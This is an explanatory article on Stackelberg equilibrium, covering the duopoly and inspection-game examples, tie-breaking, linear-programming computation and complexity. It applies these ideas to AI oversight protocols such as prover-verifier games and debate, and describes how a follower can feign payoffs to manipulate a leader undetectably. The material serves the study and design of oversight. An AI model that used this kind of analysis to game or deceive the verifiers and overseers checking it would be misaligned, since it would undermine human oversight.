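# Stackelberg equilibrium and its use in analysing AI oversight protocols

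## Games, best responses and oversight protocols

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other player, the follower, observes that strategy and responds as well as it can. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed two firms selling into the same market. Game theorists later applied the idea to other fields, notably security. More recently, AI safety researchers have used it to analyse oversight protocols, which are sets of rules that people, or weaker systems they trust, use to try to get reliable answers from stronger AI systems they do not trust.

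### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In a two-player game, each player has a set of strategies and receives a payoff that depends on the strategies both players choose. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) describes the basic version, in which the players choose simultaneously and each wants the highest payoff available. Both know the game, and each knows that the other knows it and wants the highest payoff.

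A television game of the kind called Split or Steal, which *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) takes as its opening example, shows the parts at work. Sarah and Steven face a prize of $100,000 and each secretly picks Split or Steal. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, the thief takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Suppose that both care only about their own money. The payoffs can then look like this, with Sarah's number first:

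| | Steven splits | Steven steals |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah splits | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Sarah steals | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |

These numbers rank the outcomes from a player's own point of view rather than measuring dollars, and any other numbers in the same order would work here. A different ranking makes a different game, even if the rules stay the same. For example, if Sarah is fair-minded and likes an even split best, she does better by splitting no matter what Steven does. Likewise, the same rules of conversation make a different game when an AI system's reward changes.

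A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If Steven splits, the selfish Sarah's best response is to steal, which gets her 4 instead of 3. If Steven steals, she gets 2 either way, so both of her strategies are best responses. Ties like this matter a good deal when one player moves first.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Both players stealing is an equilibrium. The two outcomes in which exactly one player steals are also equilibria, because of the tie. If both split, either player could go from 3 to 4 by stealing instead, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

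Some games have no Nash equilibrium if each player must pick a single action. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin; the first wins 1 from the second if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever faces they show, one player would have done better by showing the other face. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which choose among actions with fixed probabilities, whereas a pure strategy picks one action for certain. If both players show heads with probability one half, each averages zero and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Matching Pennies is also a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

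A strategy is a complete rule for play that covers every situation the player may meet, so it can involve much more than a single move. If the second player in Matching Pennies, who wins when the coins differ, sees the first coin before choosing, that player has four pure strategies: always show heads, always show tails, copy the first coin, or show its opposite. The last one always wins. An AI system's strategy is likewise its whole policy, meaning how it would answer any input, and not the particular message it sends.

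### Commitment and the two firms

Before von Stackelberg, economists had good accounts of markets with one seller or very many, but they disagreed about the cases in between. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (German original 1934, English translation 2011), von Stackelberg returned to Augustin Cournot's and Joseph Bertrand's models of two competing sellers and considered what happens when one firm leads and the other adjusts to it.

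Suppose, for example, that two firms make the same product at no cost, with outputs *a* and *b*, and the price is 12 minus their total output. The first firm earns *a*(12 − *a* − *b*), which for a given *b* is largest when *a* = (12 − *b*)/2. By symmetry, the second firm's best response is *b* = (12 − *a*)/2. If the firms choose simultaneously, both equations must hold in equilibrium, which happens only when *a* = *b* = 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

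If the first firm commits to *a*, it knows that the second will see this and answer with (12 − *a*)/2. Taking that answer into account, the first firm's earnings are *a*(12 − *a*)/2, which is largest at *a* = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. The leader earns 2 more than before and the follower 7 less, although costs and customers haven't changed.

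As *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) states, this depends on the follower seeing what the leader has committed to before moving, and on the commitment being absolute. The table also shows what happens in the example when either condition fails.

| Situation | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose simultaneously | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
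| Leader commits, follower sees it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Leader makes 6, follower does not see it and makes 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Follower has settled on 3, leader then revises | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

The follower cuts its output to 3 only because it sees the leader produce 6. If it sees nothing, it has no reason to change its output from 4, and a leader that produces 6 earns 12, less than if it had also produced 4. Partial observation can be nearly as bad for the leader. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who must infer the leader's mixed strategy from a limited number of past plays, and includes an example in which the advantage of commitment disappears.

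The last row shows why the leader must be unable to revise its output. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader's best response is to cut back from 6 to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower who knows that the leader can do this will not believe it will produce 6, and both firms return to producing 4. Announcing a plan therefore achieves nothing, as Conitzer points out for a similar game, because the other player works out that the announcer will want to back out. Real leaders need something that binds them to their plan. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) gives the example of a monopolist facing a new competitor.

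Von Stackelberg's analysis excludes empty threats by having the follower respond optimally to whatever the leader has done, including outputs the leader does not end up choosing. Without this requirement, the follower could threaten to flood the market until the price is zero unless the leader makes 4. If the leader believed the threat, both would make 4, and that pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But if the leader made 6 anyway, the follower would have to give up earnings of 9 to carry out the threat. Eric Maskin, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2007, remarks on the publisher's page for von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* that the model anticipated by many years what game theorists now call subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires optimal responses at every stage of a game.

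### What an oversight protocol is

The problem that oversight protocols address is usually called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand." According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the protocols should "enable a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system." They remain mostly a research subject. *Comprehension Audits* finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production.

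*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the everyday example of reviewing a large code change. An AI system submits several thousand lines of code and claims that they do what the task required and break nothing. This system is the prover, the capable but untrusted party that makes a claim and argues for it. The verifier is the trusted but weaker party, or fixed procedure, that judges the claim. It lacks the resources to work through every line, and might not understand some of them if it did.

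The verifier may also have an oracle, which is computer scientists' term for a black box that answers questions correctly. The verifier can consult it only sparingly. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use the oracle to represent human judgement or an external database. In the code review, it could be the engineer who knows the production system and has time for one or two questions.

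The hope is that a well-designed exchange between AI systems will leave a person with only a small check to make. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, a second AI system acts as critic and claims that a certain function in a code change returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding system defends its work by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that production runs a different version from the one documented. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without having read the code change.

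A protocol works if it is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the prover can get a correct claim accepted, such as the claim that a piece of code has no bugs. Soundness means that no argument can get an incorrect claim accepted, so code with a bug is always rejected. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a reviewer can approve everything to get completeness or reject everything to get soundness.

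*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out an asymmetry in these definitions. Completeness requires only that some prover can convince the verifier of the truth, while soundness must hold against every possible prover. A few honest, well-argued submissions can therefore show completeness on those cases, but rejecting every bad argument so far doesn't show that a verifier is sound, because it may still accept the next one.

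In practice both properties hold up to some probability of error, and reducing one error tends to raise the other. If a false claim about the code would require at least 5% of the program's behaviours to be wrong, 60 independent random spot checks would all miss the problem less than 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), whether the program has a thousand behaviours or a million. Guan and colleagues use the same fact for computations whose result holds even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their experiments, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries on computations that use up to 67 million.

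But the 60 checks also give a reviewer more chances to reject a correct change by mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies reviews by people who make mistakes, under a rule that one failed check rejects the claim. A reviewer who wrongly fails a correct item one time in a hundred would, over 60 checks, reject a correct change about 45% of the time. Random checking also helps little if a single bug makes the claim false, as is usual with code. If one behaviour in a thousand is bad, 60 random checks will miss it about 94% of the time. The verifier therefore needs something to direct it to the bug, which was the critic's job in the review above.

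Some protocols state the two properties in terms of rewards instead of verdicts. A correct claim earns the prover at least a certain amount on average, and an incorrect claim gains it nothing. The effect is much the same if the prover pursues its reward.

### Why the rules make a game

An oversight protocol defines a game because it sets who may say what, in which order, and what reward each participant receives. The players are the AI systems and sometimes the verifier. A strategy is a system's whole policy, and the payoff is the protocol's reward, which shapes the system during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium of the game it induces between the debaters, the system that answers the question is right on almost all questions. The verifier might be a set of prompts and supporting code, and the available strategies might be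 all the language models of a given design and size. Modelling a protocol as a game lets a designer ask what behaviour the rules reward before training anything, without assuming that any of the systems is honest. The analysis does assume that training brings the systems close to an equilibrium, which is a separate and partly empirical question.

Protocols differ in their players and payoffs. Anil and colleagues treat the verifier as a player that learns. It is rewarded for correct answers, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes". Their incentives align when "yes" is the right answer and conflict otherwise, so the game is not zero-sum. In the debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two AI systems play a zero-sum game, and the verifier is a fixed rule that computes the score. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly contrasts debate, where the human is a passive judge,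 with its own model, where the human is a player.

These two lines of work also differ on who should commit first. Anil and colleagues want the verifier to be the leader, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues want the prover to be.

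## Stackelberg equilibrium and the leader's best achievable payoff

Comparing these two arrangements requires working out how much a player can get by leading. A small inspection game shows how to do this. An inspector decides whether to inspect a firm, and the firm decides whether to comply with its pollution permit or violate it. The firm gets 0 for complying, gains 1 from a violation that the inspector misses, and loses 4 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting a compliant firm, 3 if it catches a violation and 10 if it misses one. The table lists the inspector's payoff first.

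| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

Suppose the inspector leads. If it commits to inspecting every time, the firm complies, because complying gives it 0 and violating gives it −4, and the inspector gets −1. If it commits to never inspecting, the firm violates and the inspector gets −10. The inspector's best pure commitment is therefore worth −1.

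The inspector does better with a mixed strategy. If it inspects with probability *p*, a violation earns the firm 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −4 with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 5*p*. Complying earns 0, so the firm gains by violating only when *p* is below 1/5. An inspector that commits to *p* = 1/5 deters the firm, provided the firm complies when indifferent. It then inspects only one time in five, for an average payoff of −0.2. Without commitment it would do worse than in either case, as the next section shows.

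For this to work, the firm has to know the probability of an inspection without knowing whether the inspector will come today. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) distinguishes the classical setting, in which the follower sees what the leader actually does, from its own model, in which the follower sees only the leader's mixed strategy. If the firm could read each day's schedule, it would violate on every day without an inspection. The inspector would then average −*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is highest, at −1, when it inspects every day. Followers can often learn the probabilities by watching. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes an attacker who monitors how often the police check each location and then plans the best attack against that pattern.

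### The formal definition

In general, the leader has *m* actions and the follower has *n*. A mixed strategy *x* of the leader gives each action *i* a probability *xᵢ*. When the leader commits to *x* and the follower responds with action *j*, the leader's expected payoff is *L*(*x*, *j*) and the follower's is *F*(*x*, *j*). The follower's best-response set, BR(*x*), contains every action *j* that maximises *F*(*x*, *j*). It is enough to consider single actions, because a mixed response earns the follower a weighted average of the payoffs from its component actions, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

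Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, define a strong Stackelberg equilibrium as a pair (*x*, *j*) that gives the leader the highest payoff among all pairs in which *j* is a best response to *x*. That payoff is the leader's value:

*V* = max over all *x* of [ max over *j* in BR(*x*) of *L*(*x*, *j*) ]

The leader may choose any *x*, but *j* must be one of the follower's best responses to that *x*. In the inspection game, the inspector gets −10(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = −10 + 7*p* while the firm violates and −*p* once it complies, so the inspector's payoff jumps where the firm switches from violating to complying.

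| Inspection probability | Firm's best response | Inspector's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | violate | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | violate | −9.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.19 | violate | −8.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | either | −0.2 or −8.6 | 0 |
| 0.21 | comply | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.5 | comply | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | comply | −1 | 0 |

A pair (*x*, *j*) specifies only what the two players end up doing. Castiglioni and colleagues give a fuller definition, in which the follower plays a best response to every commitment the leader could make. The follower's part of the equilibrium is then a response rule *r* that assigns to every *x* an action *r*(*x*) in BR(*x*). The leader's part is a strategy *x* that maximises *L*(*x*, *r*(*x*)).

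In the inspection game, the firm violates if *p* is below 1/5 and complies otherwise. In equilibrium, the inspector visits one day in five and the firm complies. The inspector would gain 0.2 by staying away if the firm still complied, but the firm would violate at any lower *p*. The equilibrium therefore depends on how the firm would respond to values of *p* that the inspector never chooses.

As in von Stackelberg's market, this excludes empty threats. The firm cannot threaten to violate unless inspection is certain, because it would already lose 1.5 on average by violating at *p* = 1/2. For AI systems the response rule is large, because it assigns a policy of the following system to every policy the leading system might have had, including policies that training never produces.

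### Ties between best responses

At *p* = 1/5 the firm gets 0 whether it complies or violates, so the definition of a best response doesn't determine which it chooses. The choice matters to the inspector, which gets −0.2 if the firm complies and −8.6 if it violates.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, a follower that is indifferent between several responses picks the one that is best for the leader, while in a weak one it picks the one that is worst for the leader. The weak version replaces the inner maximum in the formula for *V* with a minimum over BR(*x*). Castiglioni and colleagues credit the two notions to a 1988 paper by Breton and colleagues.

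The strong equilibrium of the inspection game is *p* = 1/5 with a compliant firm, and the inspector's value is −0.2. Under adverse ties, the inspector has to stay above 1/5, because at exactly 1/5 the firm violates and the inspector's payoff drops to −8.6. Inspecting with probability 0.21 gives the inspector −0.21, and inspecting with probability 0.201 gives it −0.201. It can get as close to −0.2 as it likes but never reach it, so no choice of *p* is optimal and the game has no weak equilibrium.

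Such ties result from the leader's optimisation and are not a coincidence of the numbers. The inspector wants to inspect as little as possible without making the firm switch, so it lowers *p* until the firm is indifferent.

The usual defence of the strong version is that the leader can often induce the favourable response by changing its strategy very slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute this argument to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004). An inspector worried about the tie can inspect with probability 0.201 and lose only a thousandth of a point. A second argument comes from the definition of equilibrium. If the firm violates even some of the time when *p* is exactly 1/5, the inspector has no best commitment, because it can improve on any *p* above 1/5 by moving closer to 1/5. A pair of strategies in which one player has no best choice isn't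 an equilibrium, so in equilibrium the firm must comply at 1/5.

Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, took the cautious view that a leader who does not control how the follower breaks ties should choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result. This matters most when the leader cannot break the tie by slightly changing its strategy. Suppose that the firm can comply with either tidy or messy records and gets 0 either way, but sorting out messy records lowers the inspector's payoff by 2. No choice of *p* makes the firm prefer tidy records. The strong value is still −0.2, but if the firm breaks ties against the inspector, the inspector can't get more than −2.2.

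A game like this is non-generic because it depends on two of the follower's payoffs being exactly equal. Von Stengel and Zamir prove that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in generic games, where there are no such equalities. With the two kinds of record-keeping, the interval runs from −2.2 to −0.2, while in the original game it is just −0.2. Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), also covers non-generic games completely.

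For most games, the choice of convention barely affects the leader's value, but it affects the recommended strategy more. An inspector that inspects with probability exactly *p* = 1/5 has no margin for error about the firm's payoffs. If an undetected violation is really worth 1.05 to the firm instead of 1, then violating earns the firm 0.04, and the inspector gets −8.6. Inspecting a quarter of the time lowers the inspector's payoff by only 0.05 and still deters any firm that gains up to 1.33 from an undetected violation. A later section covers the related problem of followers that respond imperfectly.

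### One linear program for each follower action

The jump in the leader's payoff makes it awkward to search for the best commitment directly, and in games with many actions there can be many jumps. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard way around this in 2006. They fix one follower action *j* and look only at the commitments to which *j* is a best response. Within that set the follower's action doesn't change, so the leader's payoff has no jumps and is simply a weighted sum of the probabilities. Finding the best commitment in the set is then a linear program, meaning the maximisation of a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums:

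- maximise Σ *xᵢ* *L*(*i*, *j*)
- subject to Σ *xᵢ* *F*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σ *xᵢ* *F*(*i*, *k*) for every other follower action *k*
- with every *xᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σ *xᵢ* = 1

All the sums run over the leader's actions *i*. The middle line ensures that the follower is willing to play *j*. The leader solves one such program for each of the follower's *n* actions and takes the solution with the highest payoff. If no commitment makes the follower willing to play *j*, that program has no solution. At least one program always has a solution, because the follower has a best response to every commitment.

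The inspection game needs two programs. For compliance, the inspector maximises −*p* subject to 1 − 5*p* ≤ 0, which gives *p* = 1/5 and a payoff of −0.2. For violation, it maximises −10 + 7*p* subject to 1 − 5*p* ≥ 0. This payoff rises with *p* because the inspector would rather catch a violating firm more often, so the solution is again *p* = 1/5, with a payoff of −8.6. The better payoff is −0.2, so the inspector commits to *p* = 1/5 and expects compliance.

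Both programs give the same commitment, and their payoffs are what the inspector gets under the two ways the follower can break the tie. Because the constraints use "at least" rather than "more than", the method assumes that ties are broken in the inspector's favour and computes the strong equilibrium. Adding messy records as an action would add a third program with a result of −2.2, and the inspector's value would still be −0.2.

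*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) describes the geometry behind this. The commitments to which a given action is a best response form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and these polytopes together cover all the leader's mixed strategies. In the inspection game, they are the intervals from 0 to 1/5 and from 1/5 to 1. Each includes its endpoints, which is why the strong equilibrium always exists. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner. A corner is either a pure strategy or a point where the follower is indifferent between at least two actions, so if no pure strategy is optimal, the leader can expect the optimal commitment to leave the follower indifferent.

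The computation is manageable when both players' actions fit in a table. If each player has 100 actions, the leader solves 100 programs with 100 variables each. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, note that the running time grows only polynomially with the number of actions, so doubling the number multiplies the time by roughly a fixed factor. They also list the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police among the agencies that have adopted Stackelberg models. Computing a Nash equilibrium is thought to be harder, even for two players and a single round. According to Bošanský and colleagues, that problem is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

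### If the leader does not know the follower's payoffs

The linear programs use the follower's payoffs, but a real inspector may not know what a violation is worth to the firm. The inspector can still find the best commitment by experiment if the firm responds honestly to whatever the inspector announces. Suppose the firm complies at *p* = 1/2 and then at 1/4, violates at 1/8 and 3/16, and complies at 7/32. After these five trials, the inspector knows that the threshold lies between 0.1875 and 0.21875, and committing to the upper end gives it a payoff of about −0.22.

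With more actions, there are more boundaries to find. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them with binary searches like this one. The number of trials grows polynomially with the number of digits in the payoffs, but exponentially with either the number of leader actions or the number of follower actions. Peng and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. Their own algorithm also had a problem with ties, because it assumed that an indifferent follower would give whichever answer helped the search. Bacchiocchi and colleagues call this assumption unreasonable in practice, and their algorithm avoids it by testing a point near the corner where there is no tie.

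The other assumption, that the follower answers honestly, is harder to remove. Suppose that passing an inspection is worth 0.5 to a compliant firm because it can advertise the result. An honest firm would comply whenever 0.5*p* is at least 1 − 5*p*, so the inspector would choose *p* = 2/11 and get about −0.18, while the firm would get about 0.09. But the firm benefits from more inspections. If it behaves as though violating were worthwhile at every *p* below 1, the inspector will commit to inspecting every time, and will get −1 while the firm gets 0.5.

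Chen and colleagues report that Birmpas and colleagues proved an exact limit on this kind of manipulation in 2021. A follower that consistently acts on false payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the largest payoff it can guarantee whatever the follower does. For the inspector this is −3, which it secures by always inspecting. Chen and colleagues add that the follower need not know the leader's payoffs in advance. It can find its most profitable pretence with a polynomial number of queries, by reporting different false payoffs and seeing what the leader commits to. This assumes that the leader treats each report as coming from a new follower, as an online platform might when one person opens many accounts. The deception may be almost impossible for the leader to detect, because the follower's behaviour always fits the payoffs it reported.

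The leader's value thus assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If the leader has to infer them from the follower's behaviour, the highest payoff it can guarantee may be much lower.

### Extensions that are hard to compute

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that the leader's problem becomes NP-hard with either of two natural additions to the model, a third player or uncertainty about which type of follower the leader faces. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

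Suppose, for example, that some firms are bold and gain 4 from an undetected violation. A bold firm complies only if *p* is at least 1/2. The inspector cannot tell the two types apart, so it must commit to one probability for both. It can inspect half the time, which deters everyone and gives it −0.5, or inspect a fifth of the time and accept that the bold firms will violate. If 2% of firms are bold, the second policy averages 0.98 × (−0.2) + 0.02 × (−8.6), or about −0.37, which is better than −0.5, but if 10% are bold it averages −1.04, which is worse.

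With the linear-programming method, the inspector must solve a separate program for each combination of the types' responses. Two types with two actions each give four combinations, but 20 types give more than a million. This inspector can avoid solving them all because it chooses a single number and can sort the types by the probability that deters them. In general, an inspector with many sites can't sort the types this way.

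Bošanský and colleagues study games with several moves, represented as a tree, where the leader commits in advance to how it will act at every point it might reach. This commitment is a behavioural strategy if it gives separate probabilities for the actions at each point. They also consider correlated strategies, in which the leader sends the follower signals during play and commits to act in line with them.

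| Game | Leader commits to | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One round, two players | mixed strategy | polynomial |
| One round, several possible types of follower | mixed strategy | NP-hard |
| One round, three players | mixed strategy | NP-hard |
| Tree, players take turns, no chance events | behavioural strategy | polynomial |
| Tree, players take turns, chance events | behavioural strategy | NP-hard |
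| Tree, players take turns, chance events | correlated strategy | polynomial |
| Tree, some simultaneous moves, no chance events | behavioural strategy | NP-hard |
| Tree, some simultaneous moves, chance events | correlated strategy | polynomial |

For turn-based games with chance events, Bošanský and colleagues also give a method that approximates the optimum to any desired accuracy, in time that grows polynomially with that accuracy. They leave open whether a similar method exists for games with simultaneous moves.

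Signals can raise the leader's value as well as simplify the computation. In one example, the leader prefers an outcome worth 2 to itself and 1 to the follower, but the follower can get 2 by leaving at the start. Without signals, the leader can do no better than an outcome worth 1 to itself and 3 to the follower. With signals, it can choose between the two outcomes at random, with equal probability, and tell the follower which one they will play. The follower then expects 2 and has no reason to leave, and the leader expects 1.5. The leader also commits to punishing disobedience, so that the follower obeys even when the signal points to the outcome it likes less.

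A leader may also be able to commit to payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders that promise to transfer some of their payoff to the follower if certain outcomes occur. They give efficient algorithms for some versions of the problem and show that others are NP-hard. Such promises would not help in the original inspection game, because raising *p* by 0.01 costs the inspector 0.01 and makes violating 0.05 less attractive, while paying the firm 0.01 for compliance makes violating only 0.01 less attractive. Paying the firm would be better if an inspection cost more than 5.

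The number of strategies can itself be an obstacle to computing the leader's best commitment. Blum and colleagues study games in which each player chooses a matching in a graph, which is a set of edges that share no endpoints. Even a modest graph has far too many matchings to list. In their example, the follower wants to choose as many of the leader's edges as possible, while the leader's payoff counts the edges they share after a fixed rule has relabelled the follower's edges. Either player can compute a best response quickly, but the leader's best commitment is hard even to approximate closely. If the game were zero-sum, being able to compute best responses quickly would be enough to solve it.

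A language model has far more possible policies still, so nobody can write one linear program for each. Researchers who use Stackelberg equilibrium to analyse oversight protocols therefore try to prove properties that any equilibrium must have instead of computing one.

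## What changes when one side commits first

Anyone proving a result about "any equilibrium" has to specify which kind they mean. For a two-player protocol, it could be Stackelberg equilibrium, Nash equilibrium, the minimax solution of a zero-sum game or subgame perfect equilibrium. A player can have the same strategy under two of these and still get very different payoffs, as in the inspection game.

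### Nash equilibrium

If the inspector cannot commit, both sides choose simultaneously, and no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium. If the firm complies, the inspector prefers not to inspect, but without an inspection the firm prefers to violate. If the firm violates, the inspector prefers to inspect, and the firm then prefers to comply. In equilibrium both players must therefore randomise, which they will do only if they are indifferent between their actions.

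If the firm violates with probability *q*, the inspector averages −1 − 2*q* by inspecting and −10*q* by staying away. These payoffs are equal when *q* = 1/8. The firm is indifferent when *p* = 1/5, as before. So in the Nash equilibrium the inspector visits one day in five, the firm violates one day in eight, and the inspector averages −1.25. An inspector that commits to the same inspection rate averages −0.2.

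The inspector visits equally often with or without commitment, so commitment changes only the firm's behaviour. Without commitment, the inspector will keep visiting only if the firm violates often enough to make the visits worthwhile, so the Nash equilibrium has to include some violations. If a caught violation costs the firm 9 instead of 4, the firm is indifferent at *p* = 1/10, but it still violates one day in eight because that rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. The inspector therefore still averages −1.25. With commitment, the heavier fine lets the inspector halve its visits and get −0.1.

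The firm would also prefer to lead. It can commit to violating one day in eight, the highest rate at which the inspector gains nothing on balance by inspecting. The firm then avoids inspection, provided the inspector doesn't inspect when indifferent.

| Arrangement | Inspection probability | Violation probability | Inspector's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector commits and may randomise | 1/5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
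| Inspector commits to a pure strategy | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both choose simultaneously | 1/5 | 1/8 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Firm commits and may randomise | 0 | 1/8 | −1.25 | 0.125 |

A leader that can randomise never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. To prove this, take any Nash equilibrium and call the leader's strategy *x* and the follower's *y*.

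- The follower's strategy *y* may mix several actions, but each of them is a best response to *x*. Otherwise the follower would gain by dropping it.
- The leader's payoff in the Nash equilibrium is a weighted average of *L*(*x*, *j*) over those actions. At least one of them, *k*, therefore gives the leader at least the Nash payoff.
- If the leader commits to *x*, the follower can choose *k* without loss. A follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour will choose *k* or something even better for the leader.
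- The leader's value is the most it can get from any commitment, so it is at least what the leader gets from committing to *x*.

In the Nash equilibrium of the inspection game, the firm complies with probability 7/8, which gives the inspector −0.2, and violates with probability 1/8, which gives the inspector −8.6. The inspector's expected payoff is 7/8 × (−0.2) + 1/8 × (−8.6) = −1.25. If the inspector commits to the same *x*, the firm complies and the inspector gets −0.2.

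The proof fails if the follower breaks ties against the leader. In the version of the game with tidy and messy records, the Nash equilibria give the inspector anything from −3 to −1.25, depending on how often a compliant firm keeps its records messy. An inspector that leads can get no more than −2.2 if the firm breaks ties against it, which is worse than the −1.25 of the best Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir therefore prove that the leader's possible payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its payoffs in Nash equilibrium, and also in correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. In this game the leader's payoffs range from −2.2 to −0.2, and both ends of that interval are above the corresponding ends of the Nash interval.

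The proof also requires that the leader be able to commit to its Nash strategy. In Matching Pennies, a leader confined to pure strategies cannot commit to showing heads half the time, so it loses 1 for certain instead of averaging zero. Leading can still help a player restricted to pure strategies, though. The inspector gets −1 by committing to inspect every day, which is better than −1.25.

Sometimes the best commitment is a strategy that the leader would never use in a Nash equilibrium. Conitzer gives this example, with the leader's payoff first:

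| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Playing up gives the leader 1 more than playing down, whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play the leader therefore plays up, the follower plays left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to down, the follower prefers right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing up and down with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between left and right. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it plays right and the leader gets 2.5 on average. But if the follower doesn't see this commitment and plays left, as it would in simultaneous play, the leader averages only 0.5.

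The inspector does not face this risk, because inspecting one time in five is both its best commitment and its Nash strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) identifies a condition under which the same is true for a defender protecting targets from an attacker. The defender can then choose its strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching, although its payoff may still depend on whether the attacker is. If the condition does not hold, the two strategies may differ.

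### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game, the follower gains what the leader loses, so its best response to *x* is the action that makes *L*(*x*, *j*) smallest. The leader's value is then

*V* = max over all *x* of [ min over all *j* of *L*(*x*, *j*) ]

which is the leader's maximin value. Ties are harmless here, because two responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

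John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players have finitely many actions and can randomise freely, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference:

max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *L*(*x*, *y*) ] = min over *y* of [ max over *x* of *L*(*x*, *y*) ]

Here *x* and *y* are the two players' mixed strategies. The player choosing *x* commits first on the left side, and its opponent commits first on the right. Both orders give the same payoff, as does simultaneous play, so in a zero-sum game where both players can use any mixed strategy, neither has the usual reasons to prefer leading or following.

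Without full randomisation, the left side can be smaller than the right. Suppose a prover hides a bug in one of a program's three modules, and a checker has time to open only one module. The checker scores 1 if it finds the bug and 0 if it doesn't, and the prover tries to keep this score low.

| Checker's score | Checker commits first | Prover commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure strategies only | 0 | 1 |
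| Both may randomise | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the prover knows which module the checker will open, it puts the bug in a different one, and if the checker knows where the bug is, it finds it every time. When both choose among the modules evenly at random, neither gains from knowing the other's probabilities.

AI systems often cannot randomise this freely. A deterministic system plays a pure strategy, and a system that samples its outputs can randomise only in the ways its weights allow. To mix two policies exactly, a developer would have to draw one at random and use it for the whole play. Averaging the weights of two networks produces a third network that may behave like neither. If the available strategies are all the language models of a certain size, most mixtures of those models are not in the set, so the order of commitment can matter even in a zero-sum game.

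### Two forms of guarantee

The order of commitment also determines what a designer has to prove. If the checker commits first, the designer must show that some checker strategy is good against every prover (quantifier order ∃∀). If the prover commits first, the designer must show that the checker has a good reply to every prover strategy (∀∃).

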